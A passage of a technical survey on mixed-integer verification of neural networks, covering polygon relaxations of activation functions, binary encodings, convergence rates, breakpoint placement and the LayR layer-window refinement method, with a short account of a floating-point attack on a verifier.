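The rows with fractional variables assume the best possible encoding, which big-M with the constants above achieves for two triangles. Even with the best encoding, four triangles with fractional variables enclose a larger area than one well-chosen polygon without binary variables. Adding segments can reduce the area of the fractional region towards 1.23 but never below it, because the region always contains the convex hull of the curve. The first LP the solver solves is therefore subject to the same convex relaxation barrier as a verifier without binary variables. The bound can pass this barrier only once the solver branches and starts excluding segments.

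A verifier can also tighten the encoding by imposing the tie-point lines alongside the segments. These lines are valid over the whole interval, so they need no additional binary variables and do not affect soundness. They remove part of the fractional region before the first branching.

### Three ways to count

The number of binary variables depends on how the encoding represents the segments. The general encoding uses ω binary variables that sum to 1, so a verifier can replace the last one with 1 minus the sum of the others, which leaves ω − 1.

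A second approach reduces everything to ReLUs. It replaces the curve by a continuous piecewise-linear function p with slopes m₁, …, m_ω, which can be written as

p(x) = p(a) + m₁(x − a) + (m₂ − m₁)·ReLU(x − a₁) + … + (m_ω − m_ω₋₁)·ReLU(x − a_ω₋₁).

From left to right, each ReLU switches on at its breakpoint and changes the slope to that of the next piece. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove a version of this identity with two ReLUs at the first breakpoint, so their encoding uses ω binary variables, while the form above needs ω − 1. To keep the encoding sound, they add an error variable e and set y = p(x) + e, where |e| is at most the largest distance between p and the curve.

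The advantage is that many existing tools already handle ReLUs. Schwartz and colleagues point out that verifiers based on MILP or on logical constraint solving can treat the error as one more bounded variable, whereas bound-propagation tools need some changes to their code. However, the enclosure is looser because the error band has the same height everywhere, set by the segment with the largest error. For tanh on [−2, 2] with four equal segments, the band around the chords has an area of 0.65, compared with 0.22 for the four triangles. Relaxing each ReLU separately loosens the enclosure further. At x = 0, the relaxed sum allows p to range over ±0.28, while the convex hull of p's graph allows only ±0.19.

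The third approach numbers the segments in binary. Huchette and Vielma (2017), in *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions*, give an example with four segments between the breakpoints 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where the function takes the values 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10. Each breakpoint v has a weight λᵥ ≥ 0, and the weights sum to 1. The point (x, y) is the weighted average of the five points on the graph. It lies on the graph if only two neighbouring weights are non-zero, and two binary variables are enough to enforce this:

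- λ₃ ≤ z₁ and λ₁ + λ₅ ≤ 1 − z₁
- λ₄ + λ₅ ≤ z₂ and λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 1 − z₂

The four segments have the codes 00, 10, 11 and 01 for (z₁, z₂). Setting both variables to 1, for example, forces λ₁, λ₂ and λ₅ to zero and leaves the segment from 3 to 4. Neighbouring codes differ in one digit, as in a Gray code. If z₁ and z₂ can take fractional values, the constraints give exactly the convex hull of the graph.

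The same idea works for polygons if the weights belong to their corners instead of to points on a graph. For each digit of the code, one constraint forces the total weight of all polygons with a 0 in that place to be zero when the digit is 1, and another forces the total weight of all polygons with a 1 there to be zero when the digit is 0. An integer solution then has weight on only one polygon.

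| Binary variables per neuron | ω = 2 | ω = 4 | ω = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per segment | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of ReLUs, Schwartz and colleagues' version | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of ReLUs, one per inner breakpoint | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 | 3 |

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies logarithmic codes to verification for Ising machines, special hardware that searches over coupled two-valued units called spins. Each binary variable takes up a spin, and spins are scarce. For a digit classifier with 96 hidden ReLUs, the logarithmic encoding reduced the binary variables from 192 to 96 and the constraints from 1,364 to 596, while the continuous variables rose from 1,188 to 1,284. The halving of binary variables is relative to an encoding that uses two per ReLU, and the ordinary four-constraint encoding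 would also need only 96.

The codes make a real difference when there are many segments. For sigmoid networks, Li and colleagues enclose the curve between a lower and an upper step function, and they count the variables as the steps become finer:

| Segments | Binary, one per segment | Binary, logarithmic | Continuous, one per segment | Continuous, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 48 | 112 | 208 |
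| 4 | 192 | 96 | 112 | 304 |
| 8 | 384 | 144 | 112 | 496 |
| 64 | 3,072 | 288 | 112 | 3,184 |

These totals look too small for the 784-input classifier they are said to describe, since 112 continuous variables could not represent its inputs, but the trend is still clear. At 64 segments, the logarithmic encoding removes 2,784 binary variables and adds 3,072 continuous variables for the segments' weights. The number of constraints rises from 250 to 826, and the constraint matrix has about 2.5 times as many non-zero entries.

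### Fewer binary variables and solving time

Using fewer binary variables does not reduce the number of cases. With n open neurons and eight segments each, there are 8ⁿ combinations of segments, whether each neuron has eight binary variables or three. Eight variables have many more possible 0–1 assignments than three, but the requirement that exactly one variable per neuron equal 1 rules out nearly all of them. Any gain in speed has to come from smaller LPs or better branching.

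Branching can go wrong with either encoding, as the four-segment example shows. Before branching, the convex hull of the graph has an area of 5. Each row of the next table gives the area that remains after the solver fixes one variable:

| Variable fixed | Area if 0 | Area if 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, z₁ | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic, z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One per segment, second segment | 5 | 0 |

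Setting z₁ = 0 keeps the two outer segments, whose hull is almost as large as before, so branching on z₁ doubles the solver's work but improves the bound in only one branch. Branching on z₂ cuts the interval in half and tightens the bound in both branches. With one variable per segment, excluding the second segment leaves the hull unchanged, because its two endpoints also belong to its neighbours.

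Huchette and Vielma report that logarithmic encodings often have a considerable advantage, particularly with many segments, but they also cite several studies in which branching on them gave weak bounds. They change the codes so that branching works better, while keeping the number of integer variables and the tightness of the relaxation the same. Some of the new codes use whole numbers beyond 0 and 1. The new codes made solving 1.5 to 3 times faster on harder problems. Since the variable count and the initial relaxation were unchanged, this is good evidence that the count alone does not determine solving time. However, the tests covered optimisation with piecewise-linear functions in general, and in a network the solver must also handle the weighted sums that link the neurons.

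There is less evidence for neural networks. Li and colleagues compare the sizes of the two encodings but not their solving times on a conventional solver. Their reported 13-fold speed-up comes from a different way of excluding impossible activation patterns, and when they ran the whole problem on an Ising machine, they used one variable per segment. Schwartz and colleagues say that worst-case complexity depends mainly on the number of binary variables, but that actual running times vary with the solver's heuristics. Their largest network has 6,656 separately learned activation functions, so even two pieces per function required more than 13,000 binary variables. On this network, the solver exceeded its 1,000-second limit for all but the smallest numbers of pieces.

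A verifier can usually handle only two to four segments per neuron. In that range, a logarithmic code saves at most two binary variables per neuron, or one if the verifier has already eliminated the last variable. Leaving a neuron on a single polygon removes all of its binary variables and divides the number of combinations by ω.

### Whether a solver's bound is a proof

The soundness theorem of Huang and colleagues applies to the exact optimum of the MILP, but solvers such as Gurobi, which LayR uses, compute with rounded numbers and accept small violations. By default, Gurobi accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ and lets integer variables differ from an integer by up to 10⁻⁵. Li and colleagues likewise limit their guarantees to the mathematical formulation and warn of numerical drift in implementations.

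Some of these errors do not affect soundness. If a ReLU's constant M is 100,000, the constraint y ≤ 100,000·z lets y reach 1 when z = 0.00001, a value the solver accepts as zero. The neuron then counts as inactive but has a positive output. This adds impossible behaviours, which can cause false alarms, but it removes no real behaviours. It is another reason to keep M small.

Other errors can make a false statement look proved. Rounding may shrink a pre-activation interval and cut off values that the neuron takes. The solver may report an LP optimum slightly below the true one, or discard a branch as infeasible when it contains a solution. A simpler mistake is to report the best solution found instead of the proven bound when the search runs out of time.

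Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced actual counterexamples. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 that had been trained on adversarial examples. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just calls it robust. A further change in brightness of at most 10⁻⁷ would make the verifier reject it.
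2. Use the verifier to find the most dangerous permitted variant, whose correct label wins by almost nothing.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that variant until the running network gives a different label, while keeping every pixel within the permitted range.

Jia and Rinard found such images for each of five ways of computing the network's convolutions on CPUs and GPUs. The last step works because rounding makes the output jump unpredictably. They measured these jumps for input changes of up to 10⁻⁶ and checked that no ReLU had switched between active and inactive, so the network's non-linearity could not explain the jumps.

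The counterexamples refute the claim that the deployed network is robust on those images. They don't show that the solver was wrong about the real-valued network encoded in the MILP. An exact solver could correctly certify that network and still miss an image on which the deployed one fails. As *No Soundness in the Real World* explains, results also depend on numerical precision, and here the networks ran in single precision while Gurobi used double.

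All these images lie extremely close to the boundary between robust and non-robust because the attack searches for such images. A proof with a large margin is much harder to overturn this way. But Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc adjustments, which include a safety margin chosen by feel. The margin supports a proof only if it exceeds a proven limit on the rounding error of both the verifier and the deployed network. Some bound-propagation tools already compute such limits for simple implementations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. MILP solvers with exact or conservative arithmetic existed in 2020, but they were slow, and Jia and Rinard knew of no one who had applied them to neural networks. They also suggest verifying quantized networks, which use no floating-point arithmetic.

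## How much tighter the relaxation becomes with each added segment

A solver can usually handle only a few segments per neuron, so it matters how fast the error falls with each added segment. The rate depends on the shape drawn around each piece of the curve and on the position of the breakpoints between segments.

### Boxes halve their error when the segments double

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verifier, one of the first to replace activation functions piece by piece, used boxes. As Schwartz and colleagues describe it, the verifier cuts the pre-activation range [a, b] into segments of equal width p. On a segment from l to r, the box extends from σ(l) to σ(r), as in interval propagation. The error on that segment is the box's height, σ(r) − σ(l), which is at most p times the steepest slope of σ. With ω segments, p = (b − a)/ω, so the error shrinks like 1/ω.

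If the solver finds a violation that the real network doesn't reproduce, the verifier reduces p and tries again. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) points out that the false alarm triggers this refinement but doesn't affect where it happens. The robot-arm network in Pulina and Tacchella's case study had three hidden neurons.

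Each polygon lies inside the box for its segment, so Huang and colleagues bound its error by σ(r) − σ(l) and conclude that the error tends to zero. This bound is correct, but it gives polygons only the same convergence rate as boxes, and they derive no better one.

### Polygons quarter it

Suppose σ is concave on a segment of width h, with slope s at the left end and t at the right end, and let k be the slope of the chord. The polygon is the triangle bounded by the chord and the tangents at the two ends.

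1. The tangents meet at a distance h(k − t)/(s − t) from the left end.
2. Over that distance the left tangent rises above the chord at the rate s − k, so the triangle's greatest height is h(s − k)(k − t)/(s − t).
3. The factors s − k and k − t add up to s − t, so their product is at most (s − t)²/4.

This gives

height ≤ h(s − t)/4.

Convex segments obey the same bound with t − s in place of s − t. *The Convergence Rate of the Sandwich Algorithm for Approximating Convex Functions* (Rote, 1992) bases its analysis on this inequality, and *Sequence of Polyhedral Relaxations for Nonlinear Univariate Functions* (Sundar, Sanjeevi and Nagarajan, 2020) applies it to MILPs made of the same triangles.

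On a smooth curve the slope changes by about h|σ''| across the segment, where σ'' is the second derivative, so the height is about h²|σ''|/4. One factor h comes from the segment's width and the other from the change of slope. For ω equal segments,

height ≤ (b − a)² · max|σ''| / (4ω²).

The chord accounts for about half of this height, and the tangents on the other side of the curve add roughly the same amount. *Error Bounds for Compositions of Piecewise Affine Approximations* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2024) uses the classical result that a chord differs from the curve by at most h² · max|σ''|/8.

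For tanh on [0, 2], the end slopes are 1 and 0.071 and the chord's slope is 0.482. A single triangle therefore has height 2 × 0.518 × 0.411 / 0.929 = 0.459. With two equal segments, the triangle on [0, 1] has height 0.140 and the one on [1, 2] has height 0.082. The table gives the greatest height over all segments:

| Equal segments on [0, 2] | Boxes | Polygons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.459 |
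| 2 | 0.762 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.462 | 0.046 |
| 8 | 0.245 | 0.012 |

The first two doublings of the number of segments each reduce the polygons' height by a factor of slightly more than three, and the third reduces it by a factor of 3.9. The factor starts below four because a wide segment covers weakly curved parts of tanh as well as strongly curved ones, so its triangle is lower than it would be if the whole segment had the maximum curvature. Reducing the height to 0.01 takes nine polygons or 200 boxes.

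Other smooth curves behave the same way. *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) approximates √(1 + t²) on [0, 1] with straight pieces, and 16 pieces give eight more bits of accuracy than one, which makes the error smaller by a factor of 256, or 16². No method can guarantee a faster rate for all convex curves because, as Rote notes, the parabola forces an error of order 1/ω².

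The derivation does not cover a segment that straddles zero, where sigmoid and tanh change from convex to concave, but such a segment does not worsen the rate. For tanh on a short segment [−c, c], the polygon of Huang and colleagues has a height of about 4c³/3, which shrinks faster than c² because the curvature of tanh vanishes at zero.

### ReLU and the position of zero

ReLU has no such rate, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however narrow the segment is. If zero lies inside a segment, the bound h(s − t)/4 becomes h/4, and the triangle reaches that height when zero is the midpoint. If [−1, 1] is divided into ω equal segments, the encoding is exact when ω is even, because zero is then a breakpoint. When ω is odd, the middle segment runs from −1/ω to 1/ω, and its triangle has height 1/(2ω).

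The network that computes the larger of two numbers has one unstable neuron with these pre-activation bounds, so the effect carries through to the network's output, whose true maximum is 1.

| Equal segments | Height at x = 0 | MILP bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1.167 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 1.1 |

The third segment gives the solver another case to consider and makes the relaxation looser. Asymmetric bounds make it harder to place a breakpoint at zero. For [−1, 2], equal segments do so only when their number is a multiple of three, and for bounds with many decimal places there may be no practical number that works. Huang and colleagues therefore allow one breakpoint of a ReLU to be set to zero. Two segments then represent the ReLU exactly, so adding more does not tighten the relaxation.

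### When an added segment loosens the relaxation

Adding a third segment can also worsen the output bound for activations other than ReLU. A polygon touches the curve at its breakpoints, where the error is zero. Going from ω to ω + 1 equal segments moves the interior breakpoints, so a gap opens at places where the old relaxation was exact. For tanh on [−2, 2], going from two segments to three lowers the greatest height from 0.459 to 0.285, but the height at x = 0 rises from 0 to 0.285. If the network's largest output occurs when this neuron is near zero, the output bound can get worse even though the greatest height has fallen.

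LayR adds segments one at a time and spaces them evenly, so this effect can occur there. Tighter pre-activation bounds can also cause it. If the bounds of a ReLU with two equal segments tighten from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 1], the breakpoint moves from 0 to 0.1 and the height at zero rises from 0 to 0.089.

Refinement can never loosen the relaxation if it keeps the bounds and all the old breakpoints and only adds new ones. To see why, cut a concave segment at a new point m:

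- Each new chord joins two points of the curve, so it lies on or above the old chord.
- On the left part, the tangent at m replaces the tangent at the far right end and lies on or below it. The right part mirrors this.

Both new triangles therefore lie inside the old one. Checking their cases confirms that the same is true of the polygons Huang and colleagues draw across zero. The old MILP already allowed every combination of neuron values that the new one allows, so the new maximum can't be larger.

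Partitions of this kind are called nested. Partitions into equal segments are nested if the verifier doubles the number of segments each time, from one to two, four and eight. Sundar and colleagues add breakpoints one at a time, which also keeps the partitions nested. They begin with breakpoints where the curve changes between convex and concave, then repeatedly halve the segment with the largest bound h|s − t|/4. They prove that the relaxation only shrinks and that it converges to the curve. *Global Optimization Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with Trigonometric Functions* (2025) uses the same triangles for trigonometric functions, starting from breakpoints at 0, π and 2π.

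If a verifier's partitions aren't nested, it can keep whichever of the old and new output bounds is tighter, since both are sound. This stops the reported bound from getting worse, though the solver has still spent time on a weaker relaxation.

### Where the breakpoints should go

If one segment's polygon is taller than its neighbour's, moving the breakpoint between them to narrow the taller polygon's segment reduces the larger of the two heights. The maximum height is therefore smallest when all the polygons have the same height. Since the height is about h²|σ''|/4, the segment widths should be proportional to 1/√|σ''|, so a segment can be twice as wide where |σ''| is a quarter as large.

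The curvature of tanh is zero at x = 0, peaks at 0.77 near x = 0.66 and falls to 0.14 at x = 2. The breakpoints on [0, 2] should be closest together around the peak:

| Segments | Equal widths | Best breakpoints | Best greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.89 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.52, 0.90, 1.34 | 0.027 |

Four well-placed segments give a tighter relaxation than five equal ones, which give 0.030. The curve √(1 + t²) bends most at t = 0, so the best breakpoints for four segments on [0, 1] are 0.21, 0.44 and 0.69 instead of the equally spaced 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

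Adding up the widths gives an estimate of the number of segments needed for a greatest height ε:

ω ≈ (1 / (2√ε)) · ∫ √|σ''(x)| dx, taken from a to b.

Frenzen, Sasao and Butler (2010), in *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation*, study this kind of relation for circuits that compute functions from straight pieces. For tanh on [0, 2], the integral is about 1.32, so the best height is about 0.43/ω², compared with 0.77/ω² for equal widths. Good placement therefore needs about a quarter fewer segments to reach the same height on this interval, but the height still shrinks as 1/ω². The saving grows when the pre-activation bounds reach far into the flat tails, where equal spacing wastes most of its segments.

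Glunt and colleagues use bisection to place each breakpoint as far to the right as the error tolerance allows. Their faster alternative computes each breakpoint from a cubic equation and a bound on the third derivative, but may need more breakpoints for the same tolerance. Schwartz and colleagues compute breakpoints with dynamic programming.

When a verifier adds breakpoints one by one, it needs a rule for the next. Rote analyses four for convex curves, each applied to the segment with the largest error:

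- halve the segment
- cut where the curve's slope is the average of the two end slopes
- cut where the two end tangents meet
- cut where the curve runs parallel to the chord

All four rules reach the rate 1/ω², with worst-case errors at most 4.5 times the smallest possible guarantee. None is best for every curve, and Rote constructs examples on which any subset of the rules does arbitrarily worse than the rest. For ReLU, for example, the last three rules immediately place a breakpoint at zero whenever the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, while halving places one there only by chance.

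Sundar and colleagues place segments adaptively with a halving scheme. For the sigmoid on [−5, 5], their bound on the height is 0.304 with two triangles, and it falls below 0.1 with six and below 0.01 with 14. Equal-width segments would need 16 triangles to get below 0.01. The halving scheme needs two fewer because one segment of width 1.25 is enough in each tail.

Equal heights minimise the worst local error but do not necessarily give the tightest output bound. As with the choice of lines around the sigmoid, the bound depends on the error at the pre-activations where the network's output reaches its extremes. Placing a breakpoint at one of these values can tighten the bound more than reducing the greatest height would.

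### What the soundness and convergence theorems assume

Write y* for the network's true maximum and y(Ω) for the maximum of the full MILP, where Ω lists the number of segments of every neuron. The soundness theorem of Huang and colleagues states that y(Ω) ≥ y* for every Ω. It needs four things to be true:

1. The pre-activation bounds of each neuron contain every value that the neuron takes on the input set.
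2. The segments cover the whole interval between the bounds, and each polygon contains its piece of the curve.
3. The constraints represent weighted sums and max pooling exactly.
4. The big-M constants are large enough that a switched-off polygon excludes nothing.

Under these premises, the real network's neuron values on any permitted input satisfy the MILP constraints for some choice of binary variables. The bound is therefore sound for any number and position of segments, whether or not they are nested.

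By the convergence theorem, y(Ω) tends to y* as the number of segments of every neuron goes to infinity, provided that the pre-activation bounds are finite, the activation function is continuous, and the width of every neuron's widest segment shrinks to zero, which equal spacing ensures. The program must also encode every layer back to the input. Huang and colleagues note that convergence is lost when a shorter window of layers replaces the full encoding.

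The theorem follows from the convergence of the individual polygons and the exactness of max pooling. Extending the result from one neuron to a whole network requires an error calculation like the one Glunt and colleagues make for composed functions. If the approximation of the inner function is off by at most ε and that of the outer function by at most τ, the composition is off by at most τ + dε, where d bounds the slope of the outer approximation.

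For a network, take the input from the MILP's best solution and feed it to the real network. The pre-activations in the first hidden layer agree. The outputs of that layer differ by at most τ, the greatest polygon height. The next weighted sums multiply these differences by the weights. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never have a slope above 1, so the activations do not enlarge the differences, but each layer's polygons add another τ. At the output the total is at most Cτ, where C depends only on the weights. Since the real network's output at that input is at most y*,

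y* ≤ y(Ω) ≤ y* + Cτ.

For sigmoid and tanh, τ and this bound on the output error both shrink as 1/ω². This is a stronger result than the theorem, which would also hold for boxes.

The constant C can be very large. In a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each and weights of size 0.1, every weighted sum can multiply an error by ten. An error in the first hidden layer could then grow 10,000-fold before it reaches the output, and it would take 100 times as many segments to offset that growth. This is a worst case, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but the theorem does not guarantee a smaller error.

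Convergence fails if even one neuron that matters keeps its single polygon. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, the bound then stays at 1.5 no matter how many segments are added elsewhere. The theorem also allows the bound to loosen when a segment is added, as in the sequence 1.5, 1, 1.167, 1, 1.1. A finite number of segments is certain to prove a safety limit only if the true maximum is strictly below the limit. If the two are equal, the limit may remain unproven for a sigmoid network, however many segments are used.

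### Convergence and solving time

Neither theorem bounds the solver's running time. With n open neurons, doubling the number of segments per neuron reduces the polygon height to a quarter but multiplies the number of segment combinations by 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 neurons. Branch and bound discards most combinations without examining them individually, so running time grows by a smaller factor.

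Sundar and colleagues measured the trade-off between tightness and solving time on a few standard optimisation problems, none of which involved a neural network. On one, reducing the permitted triangle height from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the gap between the bound and the true optimum from 10.46% to 0.88% and raised the solving time from 9 to 51 seconds. On another, the solving time fell from 2.0 to 1.0 seconds as the triangles became smaller, then rose to 3.6. The formulation of the problem affected solving time more than the triangle height did. At the smaller permitted height, minimising a polynomial in one variable took 3.5 seconds when they relaxed the polynomial as a single curve, and 161 seconds when they relaxed five of its powers separately.

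For smooth activations, halving the distance between a neuron's pre-activation bounds improves the bound (b − a)² · max|σ''| / (4ω²) as much as doubling the number of segments, and it adds no binary variables to the final MILP. Huang and colleagues therefore tighten the bounds of the hidden neurons before they compute the range of the output.

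## Refining layer by layer inside a window of layers

Verifiers used small integer programs to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons before LayR. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) bounds each neuron by solving a mixed-integer program over a fixed number of layers before it. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduces RefineZono, which moves forward through a ReLU network and recomputes bounds as it goes. It uses an exact mixed-integer linear program (MILP) in the early layers and a linear program in the later ones, where the MILP becomes too slow. LayR also moves forward layer by layer and encodes only a few layers at a time. Its polygon segments let it handle sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU, and refine a neuron gradually.

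### The algorithm

The user of LayR sets three numbers: the percentage p of neurons to refine in each layer, the window length s, and the number of rounds J. Huang and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Compute an interval for every neuron by interval propagation and another with the verifier ERAN, and keep the intersection.
2. Give every activation one segment, so that each relaxation is a single convex polygon.
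3. In the first layer, rank the neurons and select the top p%.
4. Give each selected neuron one more segment. Then maximise and minimise its value over an MILP that encodes only the last s operations, and store the results as its new bounds.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each later layer.
6. Go through the whole network J times. The final bounds on the output are the result.

ERAN, from ETH Zurich, writes each neuron as a linear expression in shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. Singh and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a neuron whose pre-activation is ReLU(v₁ + v₂) − ReLU(v₁ − v₂) + 1. Interval propagation bounds it by [0, 3], the shared expressions bound it by [0.5, 3], and an exact MILP gives the true range, [1, 3]. However, the shared expressions allow ReLU(v₁ − v₂) to fall to −0.5, which interval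 propagation rules out. Intersecting the two methods' ranges keeps the tighter bound at each end.

Adding a segment to a selected neuron mainly helps tighten the bounds of later neurons whose windows include it. The segment does little to tighten the selected neuron's own bounds, because that neuron's pre-activation depends only on earlier layers. Segments accumulate from round to round, so the MILPs grow. With 100 neurons per layer, p = 20% and a window of three layers, each round adds 60 segments to a typical window.

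In the algorithm, s is a number of operations, with a weighted sum and an activation counted separately, but in the experiments it is a number of layers. Liao and colleagues describe LayR as opening neurons only in the preceding layer. That description fits a window of one layer, but the published algorithm keeps the segments of every layer in the window, and most of the 2020 runs used a three-layer window.

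### The ranking rule

For a neuron with bounds [a, b], ω segments and outgoing weight w, the score in a fully connected layer is

score = w · (b − a)/ω.

In a convolutional layer, the score is just (b − a)/ω, the width of one segment. A wider segment has a looser polygon, and a larger weight passes more of the error to the next layer.

Suppose one neuron has a range of width 6 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a range of width 4 and a weight of 1. Their scores are 3 and 4, so the second neuron gets an extra segment first. If its bounds stay the same, its score then falls to 2, and the first neuron gets the next segment.

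A neuron in a fully connected layer has a separate weight for each neuron in the next layer, and Huang and colleagues do not specify how their printed rule combines them. The formula also has no absolute value, so a neuron with a large negative weight would rank last even though its errors matter just as much. Liao and colleagues, who later tested the rule against alternatives, use the absolute value of the weight to the neuron whose bounds the solver is computing. RefineZono's older rule ranks neurons once by width and once by the sum of their absolute outgoing weights, then adds the two ranks.

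RefineZono also skips neurons that are certain to be inactive. LayR's score includes no test for stability, so a stably active ReLU with a wide range can rank near the top. An extra segment does not tighten the relaxation of such a neuron, although the neuron's recomputed bounds may still help later layers.

Because the score is divided by ω, every neuron is selected eventually. For a convolutional layer, Huang and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of rounds LayR needs to refine every neuron at least once. They divide the initial width of each neuron's range by the smallest width in the layer, round up and add the results. If a layer has 100 neurons and 99 of them have ranges five times as wide as the other one's, the bound is 496 rounds. The experiments used two or four rounds, with p set to 20% in fully connected layers and 0.05% in convolutional ones. Four rounds can therefore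 refine at most 80% of the neurons in a fully connected layer and 0.2% of those in a convolutional layer.

### How early bounds save binary variables later

Tighter bounds reduce the number of segments that a sigmoid or tanh neuron needs, and they can make a ReLU's binary variable unnecessary. For example, we can add a neuron that computes ReLU(m − 1.2) to the network that computes m, the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1.

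| Method used to bound m | Upper bound on m | Bounds on m − 1.2 | New neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 | [−1.2, 0.8] | unstable |
| LP with one triangle | 1.5 | [−1.2, 0.3] | unstable |
| MILP with one binary variable | 1 | [−1.2, −0.2] | stably inactive |

Solving a small MILP with one binary variable proves that the new neuron always outputs zero, so every later MILP can omit that neuron's binary variable.

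Most of the evidence for this effect comes from ReLU networks rather than LayR. In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) recomputed the bounds of hidden neurons with exact MILPs over a moving window of layers, stopping work on a neuron as soon as its bounds showed it to be stable. To compare these bounds with those from methods that need less computation, they solved a final MILP with each set of bounds on 85 robustness questions about handwritten digits. A question counts as settled if the solver proved robustness or found a counterexample within 20 minutes.

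| Source of the bounds | Unstable neurons, average | Questions settled | Total time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 634 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 62 | 349 s |
| CROWN with optimised slopes | 269 | 61 | 346 s |
| MILP over all earlier layers | 102 | 79 | 202 s |
| MILP over a window | 102 | 80 | 155 s |

The window method left about a third as many binary variables in the final MILP as CROWN did, and this saved more solving time than the tightening took. The total times are not quite comparable, because Zhao and colleagues tightened the bounds on 512 CPU threads but ran CROWN on a single GPU. The solving time of the final MILP, which fell from 346 to 65 seconds, is better evidence.

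In theory, a window can't give tighter bounds than all the earlier layers together. The two did equally well here because each optimisation was limited to 30 seconds, and the solver often had too little time to benefit from the extra information in the larger MILPs. Although the count of unstable neurons doesn't show it, the full encoding still gave a far better LP relaxation of the final MILP, with an average bound of −0.64 compared with −24.77 for the window (higher is tighter).

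Earlier results from Cheng and colleagues show that tightening can also slow a verifier down. They tested ten robustness questions on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 50 neurons. With the small window programs and a rule that branches on early layers first, two questions exceeded the one-hour limit, compared with six without the programs. But on the three questions where a counterexample existed, the solver took longer, in one case 3,198 seconds instead of 261. Tighter bounds help a solver rule out violations, but computing them takes time that is wasted when a violation is easy to find.

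### Soundness and lost convergence

The window keeps the bounds sound because it only removes constraints. The starting bounds contain every value that the neurons take on the input set. When LayR recomputes a neuron's bounds, it replaces everything before the window with the known bounds on the values that enter the window. Every input in the set gives neuron values that satisfy these bounds and the constraints inside the window, so the MILP's maximum is at least the neuron's true maximum. The new bounds are therefore sound too, and the same argument applies to every later neuron.

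A window can still give a looser bound than ERAN, whose expressions trace each neuron back to the input. The printed algorithm overwrites the old bounds with the new ones. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues assume that a neuron's range never becomes wider than it was at the start, which is guaranteed only if the verifier keeps the tighter of the two bounds.

Cheng and colleagues warn that small programs of this kind give correct bounds only if the solver reaches the optimum. But the solver's proven bound is sound even if the search stops early, so RefineZono can set a time limit for each neuron.

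The convergence theorem, by contrast, requires an encoding that goes back to the input. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1] and two neurons, u and v, both compute ReLU(x). The network outputs u − v, which is always 0. If the window contains only this subtraction, the MILP includes only the constraints 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. It therefore allows u = 1 and v = 0, or the reverse, and the computed range is [−1, 1].

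| Encoding | Computed range of u − v |
|---|---|
| Window cuts off x, any number of segments | [−1, 1] |
| Window includes x, one triangle per ReLU | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Window includes x, two segments per ReLU with a cut at zero | [0, 0] |

Adding segments does not help in the first row because they describe how u and v depend on x, and x is outside the window. Tightening the bounds on u and v is not possible either, since they are already exact. The error comes entirely from ignoring the relationship between the two neurons. In this example, a linear program that includes x but has no binary variables gives a range half as wide as that of a window without x.

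Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, a successor to LayR, give a less extreme example. Two inputs range over [−0.1, 0.1], and the network computes

ReLU(ReLU(v₁ + 0.5v₂) − ReLU(−0.5v₁ + v₂)).

The exact output range is [0, 0.125]. Solving each layer exactly, but separately, gives [0, 0.15]. A linear program with one triangle per ReLU, applied to the whole network at once, gives [0, 0.144]. Here, too, splitting the network into layers widens the range more than relaxing the activations does, but only slightly more.

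The loss from a window depends on its length. On one of their harder questions, Zhao and colleagues found that a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full encoding. This is only one question on one network, but it suggests that a small change in s can matter a lot.

### The 2020 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested LayR on five classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and two classifiers of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Two of the digit networks use only sigmoid, and the other five networks combine ReLU and sigmoid. For each dataset they took the first four test images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01 for MNIST or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. They measured the width of the range computed for the correct class's output. The table shows the percentage by which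 this range was narrower than the one from the starting bounds.

| Network | Neurons | Layers | s | J | After one round | After all rounds | Refinement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, MNIST | 500 | 5 fully connected | 3 | 2 | 17–43% | 26–55% | 15–17 min |
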